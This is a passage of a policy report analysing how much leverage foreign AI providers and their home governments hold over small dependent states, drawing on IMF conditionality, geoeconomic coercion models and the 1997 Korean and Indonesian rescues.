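# Conditionality and leverage when small states depend on foreign frontier AI providers

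## What does a small state depend on when it uses a foreign AI provider?

Conditionality means making a loan, a service or access to a technology depend on the recipient adopting or keeping certain policies. Its best-known practitioner is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has lent on conditions since the 1950s to governments that run short of foreign currency. Suppliers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar opportunity. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, and governments elsewhere use them in schools and ministries. Most of those governments could not build an equivalent, and the company or its home government can cut off their access. It is too early to know how much a supplier could change a government's policies this way, so much of the evidence has to come from the older record of conditional lending.

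A small state's use of a foreign AI provider involves three parties. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the cloud service on which it runs. The home government is the government whose laws bind the provider, usually that of the United States or China. The dependent state relies on the provider and has no equal substitute at hand. The provider and the home government have different interests. A company that sells subscriptions loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, and it rarely cares about that customer's trade policy. The home government may care a good deal about that policy and lose very little from a cutoff. The company does not always get to decide, and in June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models.

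### Which states count as small

Small states are usually defined by population, but there is no agreed cutoff. The World Bank uses about 1.5 million people, while the Forum of Small States, a grouping at the United Nations, includes countries of up to about 10 million. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by Pong Soon Wu for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, counts Switzerland, Sweden, Ireland and Singapore as small states. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, has in mind island nations of a few hundred thousand people.

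Population is a poor guide to whether a state is small when it comes to AI. In this report, a state is small if it cannot train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) and its provider would not notice losing it as a customer.

Nearly every state lacks the means to train a frontier model. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) put about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Only 32 countries host AI-specific data centres, and hosting one falls far short of being able to train a frontier model in it.

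A small state such as the Maldives has less choice and bargaining power in the market than Germany does. Shareef describes a small state shopping for a national digital identity system. It may find only two credible vendors, its contract is worth very little to a global supplier, and its data is already in a foreign cloud that it cannot leave without breaking a service people rely on. Song and colleagues define sovereignty in AI as agency and choice, and advise governments to negotiate their dependence well instead of trying to escape it. That advice is sensible for a buyer with alternatives, but Shareef objects that it assumes the alternatives exist.

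Some states, such as Singapore, are hard to classify as small. Singapore has under ten million people and trains no frontier model, but RSIS reports that Google has committed over US$850 million there and Amazon's cloud arm a further S$12 billion by 2028. A dispute with Singapore would matter to a provider with that much invested there. Singapore is probably not small on the market test, and it is certainly less small than Estonia.

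South Korea, Greece and Argentina, whose loans supply much of the evidence, are not small by any of these population thresholds, though Greece comes close. They are relevant because they were dependent when the terms were set, since each needed money quickly and had no equal substitute for the lender. The comparison is imperfect because a lender may fear the collapse of a large borrower, which can damage banks and neighbouring countries, whereas no AI company has a comparable reason to fear losing the Maldives as a customer.

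### Four forms of supply

What a supplier can take away depends on where the model runs and who controls the machines.

Most users reach a model over the internet. When a teacher in Tallinn types a question, the text goes to the provider's data centre, the model computes an answer there, and the provider sends it back. The provider can close the account within minutes, and its home government can order it to do so. The state then has no copy of the model, but it keeps its own documents, any software it wrote around the model, and staff who have learned to use such tools. With these it can move to another model, if one is available.

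A provider can also run the model in a data centre inside the customer's borders. Governments like this because the data stays in the country and local courts have jurisdiction over the site. But the foreign company usually still holds the administrator's credentials, issues the software updates and decides who may log in, so it can stop the service about as fast as it could from abroad. It also remains subject to its home government's laws. A state that seized the site would have its own data if it held the encryption keys, but it might not be able to operate the machines.

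Opinions differ on how much a local data centre helps. Song and colleagues sharply criticise what they call "sovereignty as a service", local clouds and hardware bundles which they say simulate autonomy while deepening dependence. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, sees partial gains in sovereignty from domestic data centres, even ones that foreign firms build. Both can be right, because a local site protects against a severed cable or a foreign court's claim on the building but does little to protect against the supplier itself. Chatham House's example is the Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which depends on the United States, on OpenAI (the American company behind ChatGPT) and on the chip designer Nvidia. In Europe, OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* lists "sovereign infrastructure initiatives in Germany" and a Stargate project in Norway, but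 a buyer cannot tell from the word "sovereign" who holds the credentials.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour. Once a state has copied the weights onto its own machines, nobody abroad can switch the model off. The developer can stop publishing new versions, and its home government can forbid future releases, but neither can recall the copy. It keeps working as before but falls behind as competitors' models improve. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, but warns that models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama may still leave states dependent.

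A small state also depends on advanced AI chips. Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, according to Song and colleagues, and the United States supplies much of the design, funding and software. An export control (a law under which a government may forbid or license the supply of a technology to foreigners) can stop the next shipment on the day it takes effect. Chips already installed keep running for years, though spare parts and software support become harder to get, so a chip embargo does its harm slowly, mostly by preventing the state from adding computing capacity.

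Few states rely on only one form of access, and combining a safer form with a riskier one can remove the safer one's advantage. Around 160 countries have no AI data centre. A government in one of these countries can download any open model, but it will probably have to rent foreign machines for heavy use, and their owner can end the service as quickly as any other cloud company.

### Two governments that have signed up

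Estonia has gone further than most, with a nationwide programme for upper-secondary schools called AI Leap, led by the education ministry. The pilot year covered 154 schools, about 4,900 teachers and about 20,000 tenth- and eleventh-graders, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a network for public servants. From August 2025, teachers had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. From late January 2026, students had a ChatGPT-based application that OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers had adapted to ask questions before giving answers.

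The published figures mix people who have access to the service with people who use it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its education product "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers" in Estonia. Apolitical counted 7,700 students with activated accounts in March, just under half of whom used the application in a given week. Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026) reported that by May the education minister was putting use at about half of the 20,000. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* gives a broader figure of more than 30,000 people in the first year, which includes the public universities.

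The programme grew again in the autumn. The Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht reported on 1 September, in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), that it was extending to vocational and basic schools, with the emphasis on training teachers; basic-school pupils do not yet get the application. Eurydice, the European network that tracks national education policy, had reported in *Estonia* (2025) that the plan for 2026 was to add 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. In November 2026 Eurydice announced the expansion across general and vocational education.

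Greece's arrangement is much smaller. On 5 September 2025 the education minister, the president of the Onassis Foundation and two OpenAI executives signed the "OpenAI for Greece" memorandum in Thessaloniki, according to the Onassis Foundation. It provides for a school pilot of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for academic institutions, starting with upper-secondary teachers. The pilot includes 14 model and experimental upper-secondary schools and six of the new Onassis public schools, according to *ChatGPT Edu arriving in Greek schools within 2026*, and the ministry plans to add more if it succeeds. By July 2026 an OpenAI vice-president put the totals at 20 schools in ten regions, about 400 teachers and more than 2,000 students. Politis' *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026), which reported the speech, calls them lower-secondary schools, probably by mistake.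 OpenAI also runs a start-up accelerator in Greece, which chose 21 companies from 240 applications.

Both school programmes depend on models hosted by the provider, so any interruption would affect them immediately. Estonia would keep the 19 criteria its educational psychologists wrote for how the application should behave, and could use them to test a replacement. Its teachers would still have Gemini if OpenAI alone withdrew, but they might lose it too if the US government ordered the withdrawal, because Google is also a US company.

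The relationship is also lopsided. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so Estonia's 20,000 students come to about one in 45,000. The entire pilot year of AI Leap cost €4 million, and private partners paid half. OpenAI does not need Estonia's money, though it may well value the country as a showcase and is collaborating on a large study of learning there.

### How a conditional loan works

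Lenders have spent decades refining ways to hold a borrower to its promises. IMF practice is the standard case.

When a government short of foreign currency asks the IMF for help, IMF staff negotiate a programme with it. The government then sends a letter of intent, usually signed by the finance minister and the central bank governor, setting out the policies it will follow. The letter is formally the borrower's own plan, but IMF staff have negotiated its contents, often line by line, and the main political dispute can become whose plan it really is.

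The lender may require prior actions, such as passing a budget or closing an insolvent bank, before its board will approve the programme or release a payment. After approval, the lender pays in instalments, called tranches, and each depends on a review every few months. Reviewers check numerical targets, such as a limit on the budget deficit or a minimum level of currency reserves, and structural conditions, which require changes to laws or institutions, such as a new bankruptcy code.

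A borrower that misses a condition can still get the money. The lender's board can grant a waiver and pay anyway, typically when it judges the miss to be minor or temporary, or when the government has already corrected it. The board can also change the target, delay the tranche until the government acts, or let the programme lapse. You therefore need the history of reviews to learn how much less than the stated condition the lender would accept.

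A lender pays in instalments to preserve leverage, the ability to change another party's policy because that party would lose more from a break than from giving way. Suppose a lender promises $10 billion, pays $3 billion on approval and the rest in seven quarterly tranches of $1 billion. After the first payment, a break would cost the borrower $7 billion in future payments. After the fifth quarterly tranche, it would cost $2 billion, plus any harm from how private investors and other lenders react. (Other lenders often make their own support depend on the IMF programme staying on track, which is called cross-conditionality.) The lender therefore has good reason to place demanding conditions early.

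The four forms of AI supply fit this schedule differently. Published weights resemble a loan paid out in full on the first day, because the supplier can then withhold only future versions. Chips arrive in shipments, and each shipment can work like a tranche. A model that runs on the provider's machines, whether abroad or on national soil, is closer to a loan paid out by the minute. The supplier never reaches the last tranche, so its leverage does not shrink as the $10 billion lender's does. If anything, it grows as schools and offices build their routines around the service. Unlike a borrower, though, the AI customer can leave without a debt to repay.

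### Conditions that nobody writes down

A prior action in a letter of intent is a stated condition, with a text, a date and a measure that the government either took or did not take. AI supply has stated conditions too. Song and colleagues describe how the United Arab Emirates accepted export controls and limits on its collaboration with China in return for access to American computing power. Customers can also set conditions for suppliers. Estonia treated it as non-negotiable that nobody would use its students' conversations to train the underlying model.

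An anticipated condition leaves much less evidence. A finance ministry might draft a tax on large foreign technology companies, then shelve it because the country's schools and tax office now run on one of those companies' models. Dependence would have changed the state's policy without a threat from anyone or any effort by the supplier, which might not even know the draft existed. Some people already have such worries, including a developer RSIS quotes from its region, who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

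This makes leverage hard to measure. Counting only stated conditions misses the policies that governments shelved because they expected a supplier to object. But governments often abandon taxes and regulations because of domestic lobbying, an election or second thoughts, so counting every abandoned policy would overstate the supplier's influence. Stated conditions can also mislead, since a minister who already wants to close a loss-making state company may welcome a lender's demand to do so. Good evidence of anticipation would be a cabinet minute or a minister's account that gives the supplier's likely reaction as the reason for dropping a policy or, failing that, a comparison with similar states that did not depend on the same supplier.

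Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal instruction until parliament amended the law in December 2025. Students received the ChatGPT-based application the following month. According to Apolitical, the programme was already under way, and Estonia changed the law because the rules on minors' data were blocking something it wanted to do. The timing alone could be mistaken for conditionality, in which a state makes a required reform before a lender releases funds.

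## What determines how much leverage a supplier has?

Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1940s. Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) with Germany's use of trade against its neighbours in mind. He argued that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one with far more to lose if it stops. He therefore advised small countries not to do too much of their trade with any one great power, and devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) treats the book as the start of modern geoeconomics, the study of how governments use economic strength to influence foreigners.

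*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted as well as it can. If Estonia's ChatGPT-based school application stopped working, that week's lessons would suffer. If teachers were using a good replacement a month later, Estonia would have been sensitive to the loss but not very vulnerable. Leverage depends mostly on vulnerability, though a minister facing an election in three weeks may care more about the immediate disruption.

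Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, object that this approach concentrates on pairs of countries and misses the networks that connect them. Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared, but Farrell and Newman think large networks tend to keep a few heavily connected hubs. They argue that a state with legal authority over a hub has power over everyone who uses it, because the state can collect information from the traffic (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect).

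Besides authority over the hub, a state needs domestic institutions that can order companies to act. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could use both the panopticon and chokepoint effects in financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange cross-border payments. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them cut another country off. By June 2026 it had a way to make companies cut a country off from AI models. The panopticon effect may matter too, since everything a ministry types into a hosted model passes through the provider's machines.

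### When a threat works

Clayton and colleagues reduce the customer's decision to a participation constraint, meaning that a government gives way only if refusing would leave it worse off. They mostly set aside whether the supplier would really do what it threatens. Allowing for that doubt, a threat works when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, L is the customer's loss after it has turned to its outside option (the best alternative it has if the relationship ends), and C is the cost of complying.

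During the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while speculators were attacking the pound. Britain risked a currency crisis, so L was large. Withholding support would have done the United States little harm, so p was high too. According to Clayton and colleagues, the risk led Britain to withdraw its troops from the canal.

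The condition assumes that complying removes the danger. If the supplier might cut the customer off anyway, or make another demand next year, p should measure how much compliance reduces the risk. A supplier that cannot promise to stop at one demand therefore has less leverage than its power to do harm would suggest.

A threat is also less believable if carrying it out would hurt the supplier. An exporter that stops selling to one country has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, and may back down. Clayton and colleagues point out that reputation can restore the threat's credibility. A great power deals with many countries, and if it doesn't carry out a threat against one, the others may expect the same. It may therefore accept a loss that wouldn't be worthwhile if that dispute were the only one.

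Lost sales are a poor guide to how much an AI provider would lose by cutting off a small state. Losing Estonia's schools would barely affect OpenAI's revenue, and a provider may not even lose the revenue. Leicht (undated) observes in *Import Imperatives* that the computing power behind AI services is highly fungible, so a provider can switch it from foreign customers to domestic ones or to training its own models. When chips are scarce, cutting off a small customer could cost almost nothing. Other customers' reactions would do more damage. Leicht calls a complete cutoff a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' viability for a long time. That seems right for Germany or Japan, but it is less obvious for the Maldives, because larger customers might attribute the cutoff to a local quarrel.

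The provider's home government bears little of the lost revenue and can threaten more than the loss of AI, whereas OpenAI can withdraw only what it sells. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a great power's strength as coming from coordinating threats across separate relationships. The US government could combine the loss of an AI model with a tariff or restrictions on payments, and the customer would have to count all of these in L.

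A government can also choose whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) considers a great power that wants a small country to stop using a rival's technology. If it threatens firms individually, each firm that drops the technology makes the technology less attractive to the rest. Firms ignore this harm to others when they decide, but the country's government would consider it and so would be harder to persuade. However, threatening the government lets the great power combine its leverage over different sectors. Suppose a country's hospitals rely entirely on American models, while its banks could easily switch to Chinese ones. A threat to the banks would achieve little, but a threat to the hospitals might lead the government to regulate the banks. If the great power wants a tax repealed, it has little choice but to threaten the government,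 because only the government can repeal it.

### How much a cutoff costs

Suppose that a state buys AI services from several suppliers, and those who might withdraw account for a share s of its spending. Let e be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily customers switch. If e is 3, then a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's relative price leads customers to buy about 3 per cent less from it relative to the others. The fraction of its AI services that the state loses in a cutoff, once it has moved its whole budget to the remaining suppliers, is

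1 − (1 − s)^(1/(e − 1))

If e is 3 and the share is 80 per cent, the cutoff multiplies the effective price of AI services by the square root of 5, or about 2.24, so the same budget buys about 55 per cent less. If the share is 40 per cent, it buys about 23 per cent less.

The formula agrees with the published models. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) derive the same price increase in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their 2025 paper gives the loss as a logarithm and includes a parameter, β, for diminishing returns. The formula above is the case where β equals 1 and returns do not diminish. With β at 0.8, the value they use in their estimates, the losses fall to about 47 and 18 per cent, so the formula somewhat overstates them.

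The elasticity matters as much as the share. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for the bundle of traded goods and non-financial services, and 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. The value for AI, 3, lies between the two and is an assumption.

| Elasticity e | Loss if s = 40% | Loss if s = 80% | Loss if s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 (financial services) | 48% | 87% | 95% |
| 3 (assumed for AI) | 23% | 55% | 68% |
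| 6 (goods and other services) | 10% | 28% | 37% |

At an elasticity of 1 or less, losing any one supplier stops production altogether.

Clayton and colleagues emphasise that a supplier's power rises steeply as its share approaches 100 per cent. They conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market can protect a small or medium-sized economy from much of the pressure. The table's middle row supports them. With e at 3, moving from complete dependence to 90 per cent reduces the loss from 100 to 68 per cent, whereas moving from 50 to 40 per cent reduces it only from 29 to 23. But a second supplier helps less when it can't easily replace the first. With e at 1.78, the first ten points of diversification reduce the loss only to 95 per cent. The improvement looks larger in Clayton and colleagues' figures because they measure the loss in logarithms, which have no ceiling.

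The formula also measures vulnerability, the loss after a state has adjusted, but not sensitivity, the loss before it adjusts. In the same model, a state that loses 80 per cent of its supply and has not yet moved its budget loses about 91 per cent of its AI services, though it saves the money it would have paid. Adjusting reduces the loss to 55 per cent, and how long that takes depends on the state's staff and software.

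Share of use would be a better measure of s than spending when a provider gives its service away, as OpenAI and Google did with premium accounts for Estonian teachers. The value of s also depends on whose supplies are counted. Clayton and colleagues calculate a great power's leverage twice, once for its own supplies and once for those of its whole coalition, because it may persuade allies to join in. When the threat comes from Washington, using Gemini alongside ChatGPT does not lower s, because both companies are American.

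### A worked example: the digital tax

All the figures in this example are invented. A country uses AI services worth 200 million dollars a year. Two American companies supply 40 per cent each, and the other 20 per cent comes from open-weight models run on the country's own machines. Someone wants the government to repeal a tax on large technology companies that raises 30 million dollars a year. The elasticity is 3.

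| Who threatens | Share | L per year | p × L at p = 0.2 | p × L at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 40% | 45 million | 9 million: keeps the tax | 23 million: keeps the tax |
| The US government | 80% | 111 million | 22 million: keeps the tax | 55 million: repeals it |

The government gives way in only one of the four cases. It would repeal the tax under pressure from Washington if it thought the chance of a cutoff was above 27 per cent. Under pressure from one company alone, it would do so only if it thought the chance was above 67 per cent, which is hard to believe when a cutoff would lose the company subscription revenue.

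L may be too low in the example because it is based on what the country pays for AI, and a service is usually worth more to the buyer than its price. C may also be too low, because a government that repeals a tax under foreign pressure can lose votes as well as revenue.

A supplier can also threaten something milder than a cutoff. Leicht distinguishes raising prices and throttling supply from turning the service off. Suppose that slower service would cost the country 40 million a year, and the government puts the chance of throttling at 0.8 because it costs the supplier little. The expected loss of 32 million is enough to make the government repeal the tax, while a 0.2 chance of a complete cutoff would not have been. Throttling is also easier to deny, since a provider can blame a shortage of capacity, and the country cannot stockpile AI services to prepare for a shortage.

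### The frontier premium

The elasticity, e, depends on how good the alternatives are. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call the gap between the best systems and open or cheaper ones the frontier premium. If the premium is small, a state that loses its provider can download something nearly as good. If it is large, e is low and the loss is closer to the top row of the first table.

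Winter-Levy combines the premium with the speed of AI progress to get four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Developers have learned to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so it has both a reason and the means to restrict the best systems. The other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their names give some idea of the supplier's position. For example, tiering access to a model makes little sense unless the alternatives are clearly worse.

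Researchers usually measure the gap between open and proprietary models in months. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites earlier research that put open models five to twelve months behind on benchmarks. That range is probably out of date, and a lag in months does not directly measure how much a state would lose by using an open model. An eight-month lag that is a minor inconvenience while models improve slowly becomes a serious handicap if progress speeds up. Suppliers can therefore gain leverage every year even if the lag stays constant, which is a good reason to track the speed of progress as well as the gap.

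The premium also varies with the task. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance written after a workshop in June 2026, notes that many countries have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier models and which could run on "good enough" ones. Leicht thinks many uses need the frontier. Companies with weaker AI may lose business to foreign rivals, and a state whose attackers have better models than its defenders is in danger even if its own models are good by last year's standard. The argument is strongest for cyber defence, because how good a defender's models need to be depends on what the attackers have. It is much weaker for a school app that asks a sixteen-year-old questions about an essay, where Estonia's loss would come mostly from the disruption.

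### What the dependent state can threaten

A dependent state can lower p by making a cutoff more damaging to the supplier. In the worked example, it would only need to lower Washington's p from 0.5 to below 0.27. Borrowers have sometimes done something similar, as Argentina did with its lender.

The Stanford memo lists three sources of such counter-leverage: scarce inputs, such as critical minerals or cheap energy for data centres; a market too large for AI companies to give up; and valuable local data. Its examples are India's data and Brazil's energy. Winter-Levy thinks a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

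A small country can hold such a position. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, and Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, suggests that they could be used to cut any country off from those chips. But the Netherlands may not be free to use them that way, because a great power can try to control a chokepoint in a small country. Clayton and colleagues use ASML as their example of a target, since the United States could press the company to stop selling to China or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales.

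Most small states have no company like ASML to use as a bargaining chip, and their markets are too small for a provider to mind losing. The Stanford memo says that leverage is "unclear" for countries without such bargaining chips. Estonia has some counter-leverage over OpenAI because it serves as a showcase, and a public quarrel there would look bad to other education ministers considering ChatGPT. Such a quarrel is unlikely to trouble the US government, however.

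Small states could pool their purchases. The Stanford memo discusses a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that a coalition would buy together as an alternative to American and Chinese systems. Each member would be tempted to let the others bear the cost. The United States could also offer members separate deals to keep the coalition from forming, and a small state with an urgent need would struggle to refuse.

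### What a supplier loses by using a threat

In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea. As Liu recounts, South Korea responded by building up its own producers so that it would no longer depend on Japan. This reduced Japan's share in the formula, so a second threat would have had less effect. The Stanford memo warns that counter-leverage weakens in the same way, because a country may be able to use a scarce input against AI companies only once before they find another source.

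Clayton and colleagues extend this argument in a model of financial services, where customers who expect coercion restrict their use of the great power's services and subsidise their own substitutes before it makes any threat. In the simplest version, they stop using those services entirely, and every country ends up worse off than if coercion were impossible. The great power does better if it commits in advance to demanding less, because its customers then stay. It also has reason for restraint because a dominant supplier can lose much of its power when a rival takes even a tenth of the market.

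The model applies only partly to AI. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, but a school in Tallinn gains little when a school in Athens adopts the same AI model. Small states also have no domestic frontier provider to subsidise. They can move some work to open-weight models or to a provider from another country, but they will lose quality if frontier models are much better than these alternatives. A supplier that threatens only small states may therefore drive few of them away.

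Larger customers would notice if a supplier cut off a small state, and they can leave. According to the Stanford memo, the main reaction abroad to the American cutoff of June 2026 was concern about a "kill switch", which strengthened the case for AI sovereignty. A supplier could reduce that alarm by offering rewards instead of making threats. Clayton and colleagues find that offering a country something extra, such as aid, gives it less reason to rearrange its economy than threatening to remove something it already uses, because refusing the offer leaves it no worse off than before. Early access to a new model is one such offer, but once ministries have built their work around the model, a threat to withdraw it would work like any other threatened cutoff.

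## Who set the terms of the East Asian rescues of 1997, and were they carried out?

Between July and November 1997, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea each asked the IMF for an emergency loan. Foreign banks and investors were pulling their money out of the region, and the three currencies were falling fast. Each government accepted a long list of conditions. Korea carried out most of the conditions on its banks. Indonesia's president signed terms that people close to him then undermined. Malaysia suffered in the same crisis but never borrowed from the IMF.

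*The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises* (2003), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, gives the fullest account of who wanted which conditions. It covers Indonesia, Korea and Brazil, and draws on internal memos and interviews with people who took part in the negotiations. Because the office is part of the IMF, its criticisms of the Fund are more persuasive than its defences of it.

The crisis began in Thailand, which floated its currency on 2 July after committing most of its reserves to defending it. In August the IMF put together a package of about $17 billion. The IMF and Japan each lent roughly $4 billion, and the United States lent nothing directly. Thailand had to tighten its budget and deal with its insolvent finance companies, and by December it had closed 56 of them.

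In September 1997 Japan proposed a regional fund that could have lent to its neighbours. The US Treasury opposed it, partly because borrowers might have used it to avoid the IMF's conditions, and Japan gave up the idea. The journalist Paul Blustein describes the episode in *The Chastening* (2001), a history of the crisis based on interviews with officials. Asian governments later built a regional arrangement, but Korea had no such alternative in November.

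### Korea runs out of dollars

Korea's government had little debt, but the country's banks and companies owed foreigners about $86 billion that was due within a year. The banks owed $62 billion of this at the end of September 1997. In the mid-1990s the government had made it easy for banks to borrow abroad for short periods while restricting longer loans, so the banks depended on foreign lenders to keep renewing their loans. In the autumn of 1997 many lenders stopped renewing, and the central bank supplied dollars to repay them.

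Korea's new finance minister said on 19 November that he would seek help from the United States and Japan, but two days later he announced that Korea would go to the IMF. The IMF's negotiators arrived on 26 November believing that Korea had $30 billion in reserves. According to the IMF evaluators, only about $11 billion was usable, because the central bank had deposited the rest with Korean banks' overseas branches to cover their debts.

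Negotiations took a week. Korean officials objected most strongly to closing banks and to high interest rates, which they feared would bankrupt heavily indebted companies. They gave way on both after the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, intervened. Before the loan was final, the government had to raise the overnight interest rate from about 12.7 to 25 per cent, increase two taxes and shut nine merchant banks, lenders that mostly belonged to the big conglomerates. The IMF gave way on a smaller matter, publishing a growth forecast of 2.5 per cent for 1998 because the government wanted one for political reasons, although IMF staff expected the economy to stagnate or shrink.

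Korea was due to elect a new president on 18 December, and the IMF did not want the winner to disown the agreement. It asked the leading candidates to endorse the terms in advance, and they did, which left voters without a leading candidate who opposed the terms. One of the candidates, Kim Dae-jung, said on 11 December that he might renegotiate. He won the election a week later and pledged to support the agreement the day after his victory.

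On 4 December, the IMF (1997) announced that its share of the loan was $21 billion, or 1,939 per cent of Korea's quota, the capital subscription that normally limits how much a member can borrow. It made about $5.6 billion available at once, with $3.6 billion to follow on 18 December and $2 billion on 8 January, each after a review. The headline total for the package was $55 billion, including more than $20 billion from twelve governments as a "second line of defence". The World Bank and Asian Development Bank were to provide most of the rest.

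### Conditions that went beyond the crisis

Closing insolvent banks had an obvious connection to the crisis, but many of the other conditions did not. The Government of Korea's *Korea Letter of Intent, December 24, 1997* lists dozens of measures with dates. Korea had already raised the limit on total foreign ownership of a listed company from 26 to 50 per cent, and promised to raise it to 55 per cent by the end of December and abolish it by the end of 1998. By March 1998, foreign banks and brokers would be free to set up subsidiaries. To make the labour market more flexible, the government would send parliament a bill on temporary employment agencies in February.

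The letter also committed Korea to ending its "import diversification" programme by June 1999. The programme restricted 113 products, mainly to keep out Japanese goods, and Korea had already promised the World Trade Organization that it would end the restrictions by the close of that year.

Korean newspapers suspected that Japan had asked for the import measure and the United States for the opening to foreign banks. The evaluators concluded from IMF documents that neither measure was included solely because a large shareholder had demanded it. IMF staff had recommended both in October, before Korea asked for a loan, and had long wanted foreign institutions to play a bigger part in Korea's financial system. Former US officials told the evaluators that their only direct contribution was a penalty interest rate on the dollars that Korea's central bank lent to Korean banks.

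The word "solely" leaves room for a good deal of influence. Korea had been free to ignore the IMF's advice until it needed the money. The US government openly insisted on strong reforms, and according to Blustein, the Treasury official David Lipton stayed in the hotel where the IMF team was negotiating and pressed for tough terms. The Treasury probably didn't need to invent conditions, since IMF staff already had a list of reforms they wanted. It is harder to know which of those reforms would have remained advice, rather than becoming conditions, if Washington had shown no interest in them.

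### Why the first package failed

IMF staff told the evaluators that they had initially expected foreign banks to renew only 20 per cent of the short-term loans coming due, which meant Korea needed about $55 billion. Almost at the last minute, headquarters told the team in Seoul not to count on the second line of defence. The staff then made the figures balance by assuming that banks would renew 80 per cent of the loans.

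Bankers could also see that the twelve governments had promised only to "consider" lending, in unspecified circumstances, and that bailouts were unpopular with many of their voters. On 8 December Korean newspapers reported, citing a leaked IMF document, that reserves had fallen to $5 billion, less than half the cost of an average month's imports. Higher interest rates give lenders little reason to stay if they doubt they will be repaid, and the currency kept falling even after the government had doubled rates.

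Immediately after the election, Korean, US and IMF officials decided to press the foreign banks to renew their loans jointly. IMF management had raised the idea before the first package, but the IMF's main shareholder governments were reluctant, partly because they thought it might frighten lenders away from other emerging economies. By mid-December they had few other choices. Korea also had leverage in Washington that most borrowers lack. In Blustein's account, US foreign-policy and defence officials worried that an ally hosting some 37,000 American troops might collapse.

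Finance ministries and central banks contacted the large banks in their own countries, and the IMF helped set up a system that tracked each bank's renewals daily. On 24 December the banks agreed to maintain their credit lines while they negotiated longer terms. On the same day, the IMF (1997) announced a stronger reform programme drawn up in consultation with the president-elect's representatives. The evaluators' timeline describes this part of the deal as Korea opening its markets further or sooner in exchange for receiving its money faster. The IMF and the two development banks would make about $10 billion available by early January.

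The rollover worked. In April 1998 the creditor banks exchanged about $22 billion of short-term debt for government-guaranteed loans of one to three years, and the Korean banks repaid the loans without using the guarantee. Korea never received the money from the second line of defence. It negotiated over that money in early 1998, but by then it could borrow from private investors again.

Korea's economy shrank by 6.7 per cent in 1998 and recovered strongly in 1999. The lenders lost much of their leverage as the emergency passed, and the government's record on the conditions reflects this. Parliament had rejected a bill for a single financial regulator on 18 November 1997. On 29 December it passed the financial reforms that the IMF wanted, including an independent central bank. By March 1998 the government had closed or merged 16 of the 30 merchant banks. It nationalised two large commercial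 banks but was slower to sell them, and it never fully implemented many of the conditions outside finance.

The bank reforms are weaker evidence of IMF leverage than this timing suggests, because Koreans were already debating them when the IMF's support proved decisive. A Korean presidential commission had recommended most of the reforms earlier in 1997, and officials told the evaluators that they were more willing to carry out a policy that had originated at home.

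### Indonesia signs

Indonesia turned to the IMF in October 1997 with enough reserves to last several months. Its economic ministers wanted a programme partly because it would help them push through reforms that President Suharto's family and friends opposed. The first agreement suited them. The IMF promised $10 billion, and most of the conditions on monopolies were general and gave the government three years to act.

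Even so, President Suharto's family resisted almost at once. On 1 November the government closed 16 insolvent banks, three of which had links to the family. According to the IMF's *Annex 1 • Indonesia*, one of Suharto's sons bought a small bank and by 23 November was operating it from the premises of his closed one. Suharto's half-brother delayed his bank's liquidation by going to court. On 7 November, two days after the IMF's board approved the loan, the government quietly revived 15 large construction projects it had postponed. Meanwhile the central bank was lending heavily to failing private banks, and some of that money left the country. Suharto fell ill in early December. Over the following month the rupiah fell from about 3,700 to the dollar to about 8,000.

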